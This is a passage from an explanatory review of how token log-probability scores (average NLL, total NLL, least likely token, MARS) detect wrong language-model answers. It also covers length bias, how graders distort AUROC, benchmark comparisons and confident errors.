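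The authors therefore trained a small neural network on the quantiles together with the total and the average. The network was the most consistent method, although the plain total beat it on the Swahili questions. Unlike the total or the average alone, it needs labeled training data, which must include questions with known answers and both models' responses.

Scoring an answer by its least likely token also creates a length bias, because a longer answer has more chances to include an improbable token. If each token independently had a 1% chance of falling below a probability of 0.1, about 10% of ten-token answers would contain such a token, compared with 87% of 200-token answers. Gupta and colleagues found that this score tended to send on the longer outputs in their translations too.

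Program code is where the least likely token has done best. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, asked five models from OpenAI and Google to solve 1,711 programming problems in Python, Java and SQL, the standard language for querying databases. They checked the Python and Java programs with unit tests and compared the output of each SQL query with that of a reference query. The probability of the least likely token beat the length-normalised probability in 11 of 15 combinations of model and language. The mean AUROCs over the five models were:

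| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised probability | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Probability of least likely token | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Entropy at most uncertain token | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

The largest gap was for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Python, where the least likely token scored 0.76 and the length-normalised probability 0.58. A plausible reason is that most of a program is predictable syntax, which fills the average with near-zero values, while one wrong operator or index can make the program fail. The paper does not report the unnormalised total, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether the total would have done as well.

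The score in the last row of the table is the highest entropy at any position, calculated over the most probable candidates there. It was the best single-generation score in 12 of the 15 combinations, and the paper recommends it when generating several programs would be too slow or expensive. Calculating it requires the probabilities of the alternatives at each position as well as that of the chosen token.

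The choice between the average, the total and the least likely token also matters when scoring single words. Tokenisers often split a word into pieces, and after the first piece the rest may be almost certain. *Pisets* (2026), which describes a speech-recognition system for lectures and interviews, combined the token log-probabilities from OpenAI's Whisper model into a score for each word. The minimum worked about as well as the sum, and both beat the mean. If a two-token name has probabilities of 0.3 and 0.99, adding the second token leaves the minimum unchanged and barely changes the sum, but it cuts the mean NLL by almost half, from 1.20 to 0.61.

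*The First Token Knows* (2026) proposes measuring uncertainty at a single token chosen by position. The method takes a greedy answer, skips spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:", and computes the entropy over the 100 most probable candidates for the first remaining token. This suits short factual answers, where the first token often determines the rest. The prompt has to ask for the answer alone, because if the answer starts with "The capital is", the method would measure uncertainty about the word "The". Commercial interfaces return at most 20 alternatives per token, so they don't support the exact method.

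### Weighting tokens by meaning

Averaging counts filler words as much as facts, and another remedy is to give the facts more weight. *MARS* (Bakman, Tao and colleagues, 2024) does this by taking the question into account. In its example, the question "Which planet is known as the Red Planet?" is answered with "Mars is the Red Planet". Only "Mars" answers the question, and the rest mostly repeats it.

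MARS replaces the equal weight $1/T$ that the average gives each token with

$$w_t = \frac{1}{2T} + \frac{u_t}{2},$$

where $u_t$ is the importance of token $t$ and the importances in an answer add up to one. Half the weight is thus spread evenly, and half goes by importance. The uncertainty score is the weighted sum of the tokens' negative log-probabilities. Suppose "Mars" has probability 0.5 and importance 0.8, and the other four tokens each have probability 0.98 and importance 0.05. The average NLL is 0.15, and the MARS score is 0.36, because "Mars" now has half the weight instead of a fifth.

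To measure importance, the method hides one phrase of the answer at a time and uses an existing answer-grading model to estimate whether the shortened answer still matches the full one. The more a missing phrase hurts the match, the more weight it gets, and the tokens in a phrase share its weight equally. Running the grader once per phrase would be slow, so a separate model with 110 million parameters, trained for this task, finds the phrases and assigns their weights in one pass.

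In tests with five models on three sets of factual questions, MARS improved AUROC over the average NLL by a mean of 0.028. The gain was 0.049 on TriviaQA, 0.024 on Natural Questions and 0.013 on WebQA. On 415 medical questions it was only 0.005, from 0.624 to 0.629. Bakman and colleagues suggest that medical answers need explanations of several sentences, which may make probability-based scores less reliable. They compared MARS with the average, not the total, so it is unclear how much of the gain a plain sum would also have achieved.

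The extra computation is small, about 1.5% of what a model with seven billion parameters uses. It is a bigger burden for the developer to host a second model and match its phrases to the first model's tokens. The method's authors also tested it only on English questions with definite answers. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* describes a related method, TokenSAR, which weights each token by how much the meaning changes when that token is left out.

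A side experiment by Bakman and colleagues supports looking at the least likely token within a phrase. On TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B, giving each phrase's importance to its most uncertain token worked as well as sharing it equally among the phrase's tokens (an AUROC of 0.751 in both cases). Giving it to the least uncertain token lowered the AUROC to 0.699, slightly below the 0.702 of the plain average. They give the example of "Shakespeare", split into "Shake" and "speare". Once the model has written "Shake", "speare" is almost certain, so its probability is little evidence of whether the name is right.

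Methods that select tokens instead of weighting them can bring back the length problem. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) examines UQAC, which selects the relevant tokens of a reasoning trace and multiplies their probabilities. The product falls as UQAC selects more tokens, so a low score may reflect how many tokens were selected rather than how probable they were.

### Separating length from uncertainty

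Work since 2025 has confirmed that dividing by length does not remove its effect on the score. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) fitted straight lines to score against output length for translations, summaries and GSM8K solutions. As outputs got longer, total NLL rose and perplexity fell, as Gupta and colleagues had found with much older models.

They subtract the trend by fitting a line that predicts the score from the length, then taking the difference between the actual and predicted scores. Suppose the line predicts an average NLL of 0.30 for 20-token outputs and 0.20 for 60-token outputs. A 20-token output at 0.28 is slightly more certain than usual for its length, while a 60-token output at 0.26 is clearly less certain than usual. The raw average ranks the short output as more doubtful, but the corrected score reverses the order. Fitting the line requires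 scored outputs but no labels.

Removing the length trend works for translation, where output length depends mainly on the source sentence and has little to do with quality. On GSM8K, longer solutions were wrong more often, probably because harder problems need more steps, so removing the whole trend would discard information about quality. For such tasks, the authors use labelled examples to fit a second line that predicts quality from length, and add that trend back.

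The results fit this explanation. The authors measured how much average quality improves when a system discards its most uncertain outputs, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. On translation, the correction raised the total's score by 0.09 and perplexity's by 0.05 under one quality metric, and by 0.18 and 0.02 under another. On GSM8K's school math problems, it raised perplexity's score by 0.09 and left the total's unchanged. The total's bias toward short answers was already about right for these problems, and dividing by length to compute perplexity had removed it.

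*TokUR* (2025) found the same pattern when detecting incorrect reasoning on three mathematics datasets. Dividing the log-likelihood by length consistently lowered its AUROC. A baseline that ignored probabilities and treated shorter solutions as more trustworthy was competitive on every dataset.

Total NLL is average NLL multiplied by length, so it can do well either because the probabilities are informative or because long answers in the test set are often wrong. Aichberger and colleagues did not test length alone, so some of the total's lead on full sentences may come from length. A grader that is stricter with long answers could add to that lead. A developer can check by computing the AUROC of length on the same data. If length alone matches the total's AUROC, the probabilities are adding nothing, and the total will probably fail on questions where length and difficulty are unrelated.

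These issues mostly disappear for short answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) compared raw and length-normalised probabilities as one component of a larger score, on five sets of questions about images. The AUROCs differed by at most 0.01, and raw probabilities did better on three sets and normalised ones on two. The paper recommends raw probabilities for short answers and normalised ones for long answers, where raw probabilities become extremely small. Using logarithms already solves that numerical problem, so it is a weak reason to prefer the average NLL.

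### Which summary to use

The evidence suggests a different starting point for each kind of output:

| Output | Starting point | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One token, such as an option letter | Any of the three | They are equal |
| Short phrase | Total | Small but consistent lead over the average |
| Full sentence stating one fact | Total, or a meaning-weighted average | The plain average dilutes the fact |
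| Program code | Least likely token, or highest token entropy | One wrong token can break the program |
| Translation | Total or average, corrected for length | Length says little about quality |
| Worked mathematics | Total, checked against length alone | Long solutions are more often wrong |

The average is the most common of these scores in published comparisons, but it is not the first choice in any row of the table. It is a reasonable default when outputs vary widely in length for reasons unrelated to quality and the developer has no sample to fit a correction on. A developer who stores the total, the token count and the lowest log-probability for each answer can later compute every score in the table except the entropy and the meaning-weighted average.

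Prompting for a short answer can help more than changing the summary. In Aichberger and colleagues' experiments, the total NLL had a mean AUROC of 0.72 on short phrases and 0.62 on full sentences answering the same questions, with the same Llama judge. That 0.10 gap is larger than the 0.07 gap between the total and the average on sentences. If an application needs only a name, date or number, asking for just that also makes the choice of summary much less important.

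The table omits long explanatory answers because no simple summary has a clear advantage on them. On Huang and colleagues' customer-support answers, a score based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.663. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.772, but it required access to those activations, labelled answers and a second pass through the model.

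## Testing the score against right and wrong answers

Average NLL is easiest to test on short factual answers, because most of them are plainly right or wrong. Published AUROCs on such answers still range from 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.91. This spread comes partly from differences in the models and questions, and partly from how researchers decided which answers were right.

### Setting up the test

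A developer can test the score on a few hundred questions:

1. Draw a random sample of the questions the system will receive. Have the model answer each one with the prompt and decoding settings of the finished system, and store the average NLL and the token count.
2. Grade every answer as right or wrong without looking at its score. If a program does the grading, have a person grade part of the sample as a check.
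3. Compute the AUROC.
4. Put an interval around it with the bootstrap: draw a new sample of the same size from the graded answers, allowing repeats, and recompute the AUROC. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.
5. Compute the AUROC of the token count on the same answers.

The width of the interval depends heavily on the number of right answers or wrong answers in the sample, whichever is smaller. For an AUROC of 0.70, a standard approximation gives a margin of about ±0.05 with 500 answers, half of them wrong. If only 50 of the 500 are wrong, the margin grows to ±0.08. With 100 answers, half of them wrong, it is ±0.10, which is too wide to tell a weak score from a good one.

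Token count is the baseline the score has to beat. An AUROC of 0.35 for length is as informative as 0.65, since it means shorter answers are more often wrong.

### How a grader can distort the result

Grading by hand is slow, so most researchers use a program that compares each answer with a reference. A common choice is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. Recall is the length of that sequence divided by the reference's length, precision is the same length divided by the answer's length, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. The researcher then picks a threshold, often 0.3, and counts answers that score above it as right.

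Suppose the reference is "Paris". The answer "Paris" has an F1 of 1. "The capital of France is Paris" is also right and has a recall of 1, but it fails because its five extra words reduce its precision to one-sixth and its F1 to 0.29.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out what such mistakes do to AUROC. If the grader's errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, they pull the measured AUROC towards 0.5 but leave the expected ranking of methods unchanged, as long as the grader is right more often than not. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* gives a simple formula for a grader that flips each label with probability $p$:

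$$\text{measured AUROC} = (1-2p) \times \text{true AUROC} + p .$$

When right and wrong answers are equally common, flipping one correctness label in ten lowers the measured AUROC from a true value of 0.80 to 0.74, or from 0.70 to 0.66.

If grading errors are related to the score, they can change how different scores rank. Suppose there are 50 short and 50 long answers, and half of each group is right, so length is unrelated to correctness. The grader marks 10 of the 25 right long answers as wrong and makes no other mistake. It then counts 25 short and 15 long answers as right, and 25 short and 35 long answers as wrong. Using length alone as the uncertainty score gives an AUROC of 0.60 on these labels, although the true AUROC is 0.50. A score that falls with length gets 0.40. Such a grader therefore inflates the AUROC of total NLL, which rises with length, and lowers that of average NLL wherever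 average NLL falls with length.

Santilli and colleagues then looked for the effect in real data. They combined seven graders with eight uncertainty methods, four models of about seven billion parameters and four question sets (TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SimpleQA and SQuAD, whose questions come with a passage). The prompt asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", and the models used greedy decoding. Changing only the grader changed the AUROCs and the ranking of the methods. Token and character counts looked competitive under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but ranked last when language models graded the answers.

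To find out which graders to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four people judge each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The two language-model graders agreed best with the human judgments. One was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with a grading prompt, and the other was AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent. How well ROUGE-L F1 agreed depended strongly on the threshold for counting an answer as correct, and the best threshold varied with the question set and the wordiness of the answers. ROUGE-L recall ignores the length of the answer, but it would also accept an answer that lists the right option among wrong ones, such as "Paris, Lyon or Toulouse".

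The human check would miss errors in the reference answers, because the annotators judged whether an answer matched the reference and were told not to use their own knowledge. Santilli and colleagues also warn against using the same model as judge and as part of the uncertainty method, because its mistakes could then affect both.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how large the distortion can be for perplexity. It compares ROUGE-L, at a threshold of 0.3, with GPT-4o-mini as a judge on the same answers:

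| Model and grader | NQ-Open | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE-L | 0.709 | 0.703 | 0.733 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, judge | 0.700 | 0.687 | 0.789 |
| Mistral-7B, ROUGE-L | 0.852 | 0.516 | 0.843 |
| Mistral-7B, judge | 0.584 | 0.500 | 0.627 |

For Mistral on NQ-Open, perplexity's result is excellent when answers are labeled with ROUGE but poor when the judge labels them. The paper reports a drop of 45.9%, but it divides the difference by the lower value. Measured from the starting value of 0.852, the drop is 31%. For Llama on TriviaQA, perplexity does better with the judge than with ROUGE, so subtracting a fixed amount from published ROUGE figures would not correct them.

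Three annotators also graded 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. They agreed with only 40% of the "wrong" grades from ROUGE-L, compared with 74% of those from the judge. The researchers chose the sample to include many answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so these rates do not describe ordinary answers.

The evidence on length is less settled than the evidence on ROUGE, so length has to be measured on each set of answers. Santilli and colleagues found that length ranked last under model judges, but *The Illusion of Progress* reports that the mean and standard deviation of answer length can match or beat semantic entropy. One possible reason is that answers its judge labels as refusals count as wrong, and a refusal is usually longer than a name or a date. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, answer length was among the three best methods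 in 31% of cases even with several model judges, compared with 12.5% for perplexity.

### Making the grading more reliable

Researchers can make a method rank higher by choosing which grader marks the answers. To show this, *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* picks the most favourable grader for each method and counts how often the method reaches the top three. Perplexity does so in 44% of cases, up from 12.5%, and the total NLL of one greedy answer does so in 69%, up from 37.5%.

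The paper's main remedy is to grade the answers several times with different judge models and prompts, compute an AUROC from each set of labels, and average the AUROCs. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the measured AUROC can reach 0.04. This gives a margin of about 0.08 either way, which is as large as many published differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halves the standard deviation, and using more than ten reduces it little further. Averaging cannot remove a mistake that all the judges share, so it does not replace grading some answers by hand.

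Another remedy is to use tasks that a program can check exactly, such as code with unit tests or text that must meet stated constraints. This eliminates disagreement between graders, but a method that ranks generated code well may still rank trivia answers badly.

The paper also proposes two tests that need no grading. One mixes ordinary questions with unanswerable or controversial ones, and the other shuffles a growing share of the words in a passage. A good uncertainty score should be higher for the unanswerable or controversial questions and should rise as more words are shuffled. These tests show whether the score responds to unfamiliar or damaged input, but not whether it can identify wrong answers to ordinary questions.

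The paper combines the results using the Elo rating system from chess. Each pairing of a model and a dataset counts as a game, and the method with the higher AUROC wins. A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one. Perplexity was rated above average on instruction-tuned models but was not the best choice for any task. Dividing by length hurt performance in almost every setting except the shuffled passages.

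### Three small models on two question sets

Nguyen ran the most direct test of whether average NLL, which needs no training, can replace a trained detector. The test used average log-probability, which is the same score with its sign reversed. Three models each answered between 931 and 999 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice set with ten options per question and 14 subject areas, and 500 open questions from TriviaQA. Nguyen compared the score with a classifier that predicts from the question alone whether the small model will answer correctly. The classifier was a simplified version of RouteLLM, a published system, and was trained on 1,000 labelled MMLU-Pro questions for each model.

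The AUROCs were as follows, with 95% bootstrap intervals where Nguyen gives them:

| Model | MMLU-Pro, log-probability | MMLU-Pro, classifier | TriviaQA, log-probability | TriviaQA, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.714 (0.683–0.746) | 0.664 (0.629–0.699) | 0.828 | 0.564 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.650 (0.616–0.687) | 0.662 (0.628–0.701) | 0.800 | 0.512 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.678 (0.644–0.716) | 0.676 (0.641–0.710) | 0.717 | 0.562 |

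The abstract gives 0.833 as the upper end for log-probability on TriviaQA, but the highest per-model figure is 0.828.

On MMLU-Pro, log-probability clearly outperformed the classifier only for Qwen. The difference was 0.049, with a bootstrap interval from 0.008 to 0.087. The two scores' separate intervals overlap, but both scores were tested on the same questions, so the interval for the difference is the right comparison. The other two models showed no real difference. The abstract's claim that the classifier "never exceeds" log-probability is slightly too strong, since the classifier was ahead by 0.012 on Llama.

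On TriviaQA the classifier fell to an average of 0.546, little better than guessing, while log-probability rose to 0.782. Nguyen attributes the classifier's drop to its having learned which kinds of MMLU-Pro question are easy, since trivia questions are of different kinds. Log-probability depends on how the model generates its answer and needs no example questions. This is good evidence for using the score when there are no labels or when the questions are likely to change. Nguyen did not test a classifier trained on trivia questions, so the result does not show that log-probability would beat one.

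Other free signals did worse than log-probability. On MMLU-Pro, the model's advance prediction of whether it could answer had an AUROC of 0.562 to 0.638, and the word overlap between two of its answers had an AUROC of 0.504 to 0.604. Averaging log-probability with the advance prediction gave a lower AUROC than log-probability alone for all three models.

The grading is the weakest part of the study. A second model, Claude Opus 4.5, interpreted most of the MMLU-Pro replies, and in an audit of 100 it disagreed with another judge on 13%. Random mistakes of this kind would lower every AUROC without changing the comparison. For TriviaQA, Nguyen switched to a program that counts an answer as right if it contains the reference answer. Long answers are more likely to contain it and may also have lower average NLLs, so this grader could inflate the score's AUROC. Nguyen reports no baseline for length,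 and the change of grader may explain part of the rise from 0.681 to 0.782 between the two datasets. The three models tested are also small, with only seven or eight billion parameters each.

### Where it ranks in recent benchmarks

In larger comparisons, average NLL, usually called perplexity, ranks in the middle of the methods tested or somewhat higher. The broadest is OpenHalDet, in which Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and excluded refusals. Over eight question-answering sets, perplexity averaged 0.760 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.712 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.666 for Qwen3-8B and 0.672 for Qwen3-14B. Among methods that need no training, it came first on both Llama models, though by less than 0.001 on the smaller one. On both Qwen models it came second, 0.07 to 0.10 behind self-evaluation, in which the model judges its own finished answer. SAPLMA, a classifier trained on the model's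 internal activations, did better than perplexity on all four models, scoring 0.74 to 0.81.

Two other papers allow a comparison with semantic entropy. One is *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026). The other is by Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, whose first author is not the Nguyen of the previous test. The table gives the range of AUROCs in each comparison:

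| Source | Questions | Perplexity or average NLL | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Eight sets, averaged | 0.67–0.76 | 0.59–0.66 |
| *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* | NQ | 0.70–0.76 | 0.74–0.81 |
| *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* | WQ | 0.65–0.72 | 0.70–0.73 |
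| *The Illusion of Progress*, judge | Three sets | 0.50–0.79 | 0.70–0.83 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Three sets | 0.48–0.83 | 0.55–0.72 |

Whether perplexity or semantic entropy detects errors better varies by source. Li and colleagues sampled five answers per question, compared with ten in *The Illusion of Progress*, and replaced the model that usually decides whether two answers mean the same thing. Even within *Semantic Token Clustering*, perplexity was ahead on a third question set, scoring 0.86 to 0.89 against 0.82 to 0.84 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy can detect more errors, but sampling extra answers does not guarantee a better result.

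Nguyen and colleagues also compared average with total negative log-likelihood, across five models and three question sets. The mean AUROC was 0.715 for the total and 0.646 for the average, which agrees with the results of Aichberger and colleagues. But they graded answers with ROUGE-L F1, which can inflate the total's AUROC. For Gemma-7B on a set of science questions, moving the grader's threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the average's AUROC from 0.751 to 0.818 and the total's from 0.726 to 0.823, so which score did better depended on the threshold.

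Hobelsberger and colleagues tested total NLL on a small Llama model. On TriviaQA it scored 0.841, higher than agreement among sampled answers (0.793) and the confidence the model stated in words (0.700). On yes/no questions, where the total equals the average, it scored only 0.673.

Some figures in OpenHalDet are less reliable than their two decimal places suggest. Every result for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, is a multiple of 1/128. Comparing 64 pairs of right and wrong answers would produce this pattern, for example with eight right and eight wrong answers, and a test that small has a margin of error of about 0.3 either way. The tables also show no AUROC below 0.50, although dozens are between 0.50 and 0.52. Uninformative scores should fall below 0.50 about half the time, so the researchers may have reversed any score that ranked answers the wrong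 way, in which case a reported 0.53 could have been 0.47 before the reversal.

### What an AUROC of 0.7 means for one answer

An AUROC near 0.7 is typical of these results, and it says little about any single answer. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 400 wrong. Assume that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and flag every answer above the midpoint between their centres:

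| AUROC | Wrong answers flagged, of 400 | Right answers flagged, of 600 | Share wrong among flagged | Share wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 228 | 257 | 47% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 258 | 213 | 55% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 290 | 166 | 64% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 327 | 109 | 75% | 13% |

Before looking at the score, the developer would give any answer a 40% chance of being wrong. At an AUROC of 0.7, that chance rises to 55% if the answer is flagged and falls to 27% if it isn't. Even an answer with a higher NLL than 98% of right answers would have only about a 69% chance of being wrong.

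The share of flagged answers that are actually wrong depends on how common errors are, even though AUROC does not. If only 100 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, 83% of the answers caught by the same flag at the same AUROC would be correct. The score is therefore much better suited to sorting many answers, where moderate differences in risk add up, than to deciding whether to believe a single answer.

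### Confident errors

Wrong answers with low NLL are the most harmful errors, because any threshold that catches them also rejects most right answers. One cause is that a language model learns from its training text to predict what people write, so a falsehood that people often repeat can be the most probable answer. For example, Mercury is the planet nearest to Earth on average over time, but many people believe it is Venus. A model asked this question might give "Venus" a probability of 0.9. The NLL would then be 0.11, lower than for many right answers about obscure facts.

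TruthfulQA, a question set about common misconceptions, gives an idea of how much this matters. In the tests by Li and colleagues, perplexity did worse there than on TriviaQA for every model:

| Model | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.831 | 0.558 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.910 | 0.616 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.788 | 0.658 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.757 | 0.632 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.780 | 0.689 |

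The two sets differ in other ways, including how easy the answers are to grade, so misconceptions may not explain the whole gap. SAPLMA reached 0.75 to 0.86 on TruthfulQA for the same models, which suggests that their activations contain information about these errors that the token probabilities don't reflect. But it was trained on other TruthfulQA questions, so it may have learned patterns specific to that set.

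Models also make confident mistakes on questions they can answer correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions that a model got right repeatedly. They then put a short text in front of each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the answer became wrong. One of their measures of certainty was the probability of the first answer token, which is close to what average NLL measures when the answer is a word or two.

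For each model, Simhi and colleagues chose the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still above it. About a fifth of Mistral-7B's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, and about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Confident errors also recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. For Llama on TriviaQA, the sets of confident errors under two different introductory texts overlapped by 27% (shared questions divided by all questions in either set), compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size.

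*HACK* (2025) found a similar range, 9% to 43%, with other prompts and measures of certainty. Neither range estimates how often confident errors occur in ordinary use, because the researchers selected questions that the models could answer and used prompts that led them to give wrong answers. The selection also excluded misconceptions, where the model consistently gives the wrong answer, so neither range includes those errors.

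Sampling the model again does not reliably expose a wrong answer. Hobelsberger and colleagues point out that a model can repeat the same wrong answer in every sample, which makes agreement between samples look like confidence. Catching such an error requires evidence from outside the model's token probabilities, such as a search result or an answer from a second model with different knowledge gaps.

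### Right answers with several wordings

The opposite mistake, a high score for a right answer, often happens when the model splits its probability among several wordings. If it splits all of its probability equally among three one-token wordings of the right answer, each has an NLL of 1.10. A wrong one-token answer to another question, with probability 0.6, has an NLL of 0.51, so the right answer looks more doubtful than the wrong one. Extra predictable tokens would lower the average, so the effect is largest for the shortest answers.

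The score cannot distinguish real doubt between different answers from uncertainty over how to word the same answer. Nguyen and colleagues asked Gemma-7B which country has the most coastline. The model gave "Russia" a probability of 0.147, "Canada", the right answer, 0.136, and "Indonesia" 0.114. The NLL of "Russia" is 1.92, which reflects competition between different answers. A right answer with seven equally likely one-token wordings would have a similar NLL of 1.95.

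Unusual wording can also cause grading errors. Santilli and colleagues note that rare words in a right answer may raise its uncertainty score and reduce its overlap with the reference, so a word-matching grader marks it wrong. The high score then appears to be correct, which raises the measured AUROC.

A fixed answer format reduces both problems because it leaves the model fewer ways to phrase the same answer. In *The Illusion of Progress*, adding five example questions and their answers to the prompt raised perplexity's mean AUROC under the model judge from 0.725 to 0.784 for Llama and from 0.579 to 0.645 for Mistral. The examples may also have changed which questions the models got right, so the format may not account for the whole gain. The examples make the prompt only slightly longer, and a developer can measure their effect by running the test with and without them.

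## Long answers and step-by-step reasoning

In Aichberger and colleagues' tests, average NLL separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well when the answers were short phrases, but did little better than guessing when they were full sentences. Worked solutions, programs and agents' logs often run to thousands of tokens, most of which have little bearing on whether the result is right.

### How a long answer hides one doubtful token

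Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.98 to every token in a 500-token solution except one digit, which determines the result and has a probability of only 0.3. That digit's NLL is 1.20, compared with 0.02 for each of the other tokens, but it raises the average only from 0.020 to 0.022. In a ten-token answer, the same digit would raise the average to 0.138.

A rise of 0.002 is hard to distinguish from differences caused by wording. Two harmless word choices with probability 0.55 each add as much NLL as the doubtful digit, and a long solution contains many such choices. Total NLL doesn't help, because it also rises by 12%, from 10.0 to 11.2, and it always ranks solutions of equal length in the same order as the average. Looking for the least likely token would find the digit in this example, but most long texts contain an improbable token somewhere, whether or not they are right.

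Dilution matters less if a mistake makes the following text harder to predict, because the mistake then raises the negative log-likelihood of many tokens. It matters more if the model continues smoothly from the mistake, as Ma and colleagues warned.

### A proof that a wrong copy can score well

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can make a mistake that has almost no effect on its perplexity. The paper studies a copying task, where correctness is easy to define. A model using greedy decoding receives a string of bits followed by a stop symbol and has to repeat the bits, so the correct output for 01010| is 01010.

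Their log-perplexity is an average NLL on the correct string, not on the model's output. At each position, it uses the probability of the correct next bit, given the prompt and the bits the model has already written.

The proof relies on a continuity property that Pasten and colleagues established in 2025 for a broad class of transformers, which includes most designs in current use. Take two prompts of equal length that end in the same symbol. If they differ in a small enough fraction of positions, the model's next-token probabilities for them are almost the same. For any tolerance, however small, there is a fraction that guarantees it. The argument then runs as follows:

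1. Suppose there is an endless bitstring α, and the model correctly copies its first N bits for every N. It always gives the right bit a probability above one half by some fixed margin.
2. Take the first N bits of α and flip one of them to make a new string, β. The two prompts differ in a single position, so for large N the fraction of differing positions is as small as the continuity property requires.
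3. The model's probabilities are therefore almost the same for both prompts. Every bit of α still has a probability above one half, so greedy decoding writes α when the task is to copy β. The copy is wrong at the flipped bit.
4. The log-perplexity of β averages N terms. All but one nearly match the terms for α. The remaining term, for the flipped bit, can be large, but numerical precision limits its size, and dividing by N shrinks its effect towards zero.

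The gap between the log-perplexity of the miscopied string β and that of the correctly copied string α thus shrinks to zero as the strings get longer. If the model gives every bit of α a probability of at least $1-\gamma$, the log-perplexity of β is at most slightly above $-\ln(1-\gamma)$ for long strings. If the model copies α with complete certainty, the log-perplexity of β approaches zero.

For example, suppose the strings have 1,000 bits and the model gives each bit of α a probability of 0.999 under either prompt. The log-perplexity of α is 0.001. On β, the correct value of the flipped bit has a probability of 0.001 and an NLL of 6.91, which raises the average to 0.008. Both averages are close to zero, although the model copies α correctly and β incorrectly.

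The score on the model's own output is even lower. When the model writes α in place of β, every bit it writes has a probability of 0.999, so the average NLL is 0.001, the same as for a correct copy. This follows from step 3 alone, not from averaging. Scoring the least likely token would also miss the mistake, because the output contains no improbable token.

Random sampling makes little difference to the result when the model is confident enough. The chance of flipping any bit by accident while copying α is at most $N\gamma$, which is 10% for 100 bits if the model copies each one correctly with probability 0.999. If $N\gamma$ is small and the two prompts give similar enough probabilities, the model will most likely still write α when the task is to copy β.

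Veličković and colleagues tested the prediction with a string of zeros as α and the same string ending in a one as β. They used a small transformer trained to copy strings of up to 16 bits, and they prompted Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight Google model, to copy strings too. As the strings grew, each model's predictions for α and β converged, the probability of copying β correctly collapsed, and the two log-perplexities moved closer together. The Gemma results were noisier, partly because the model sometimes tried to end its output early.

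The theorem shows that such errors exist, so a low average NLL doesn't guarantee a correct answer. It doesn't show that these errors are common. It concerns strings that differ by one bit from a string the model copies confidently, and it doesn't establish how long an ordinary prompt would have to be for the effect to appear. Wrong answers to typical questions can still have a higher average NLL than right ones, as they do on TriviaQA. A familiar puzzle with one changed detail might cause a similar error, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

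The same paper shows how overconfidence can make a more accurate model look worse. Suppose a model chooses between two classes, always with confidence $1-\gamma$, and is right a fraction $a$ of the time. Its log-perplexity on the correct classes is

$$-a\ln(1-\gamma) - (1-a)\ln\gamma .$$

A model with 90% accuracy and a confidence of 0.90 has an average NLL of 0.33 on the correct answers. A model with 92% accuracy and a confidence of 0.99 has an average of 0.38, so perplexity is lower for the less accurate model. On a model's own outputs, the NLL would be $-\ln(1-\gamma)$ for every answer, right or wrong, where $1-\gamma$ is the model's confidence. Its AUROC would therefore be exactly 0.5.

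### Comparing attempts at the same question

For hard problems, developers often sample several reasoning traces and choose among their answers. To help them choose, a score has to separate right from wrong attempts at the same question, and an ordinary AUROC doesn't measure that.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the first question are right, and all ten have a certainty of one. Only one response to the second is right, and all ten have a certainty of zero. The AUROC is 0.9 across all 20 responses but 0.5 within each question, because responses to the same question have identical scores. The score identifies the easier question but can't help choose an answer to either.

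They therefore computed AUROC separately for each question that had both right and wrong responses, then averaged the values. They tested five open-weight models on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and 2025) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), using four measures of certainty averaged over the whole response. One was the log-probability of the most probable token at each position, which under greedy decoding is average NLL with the sign reversed.

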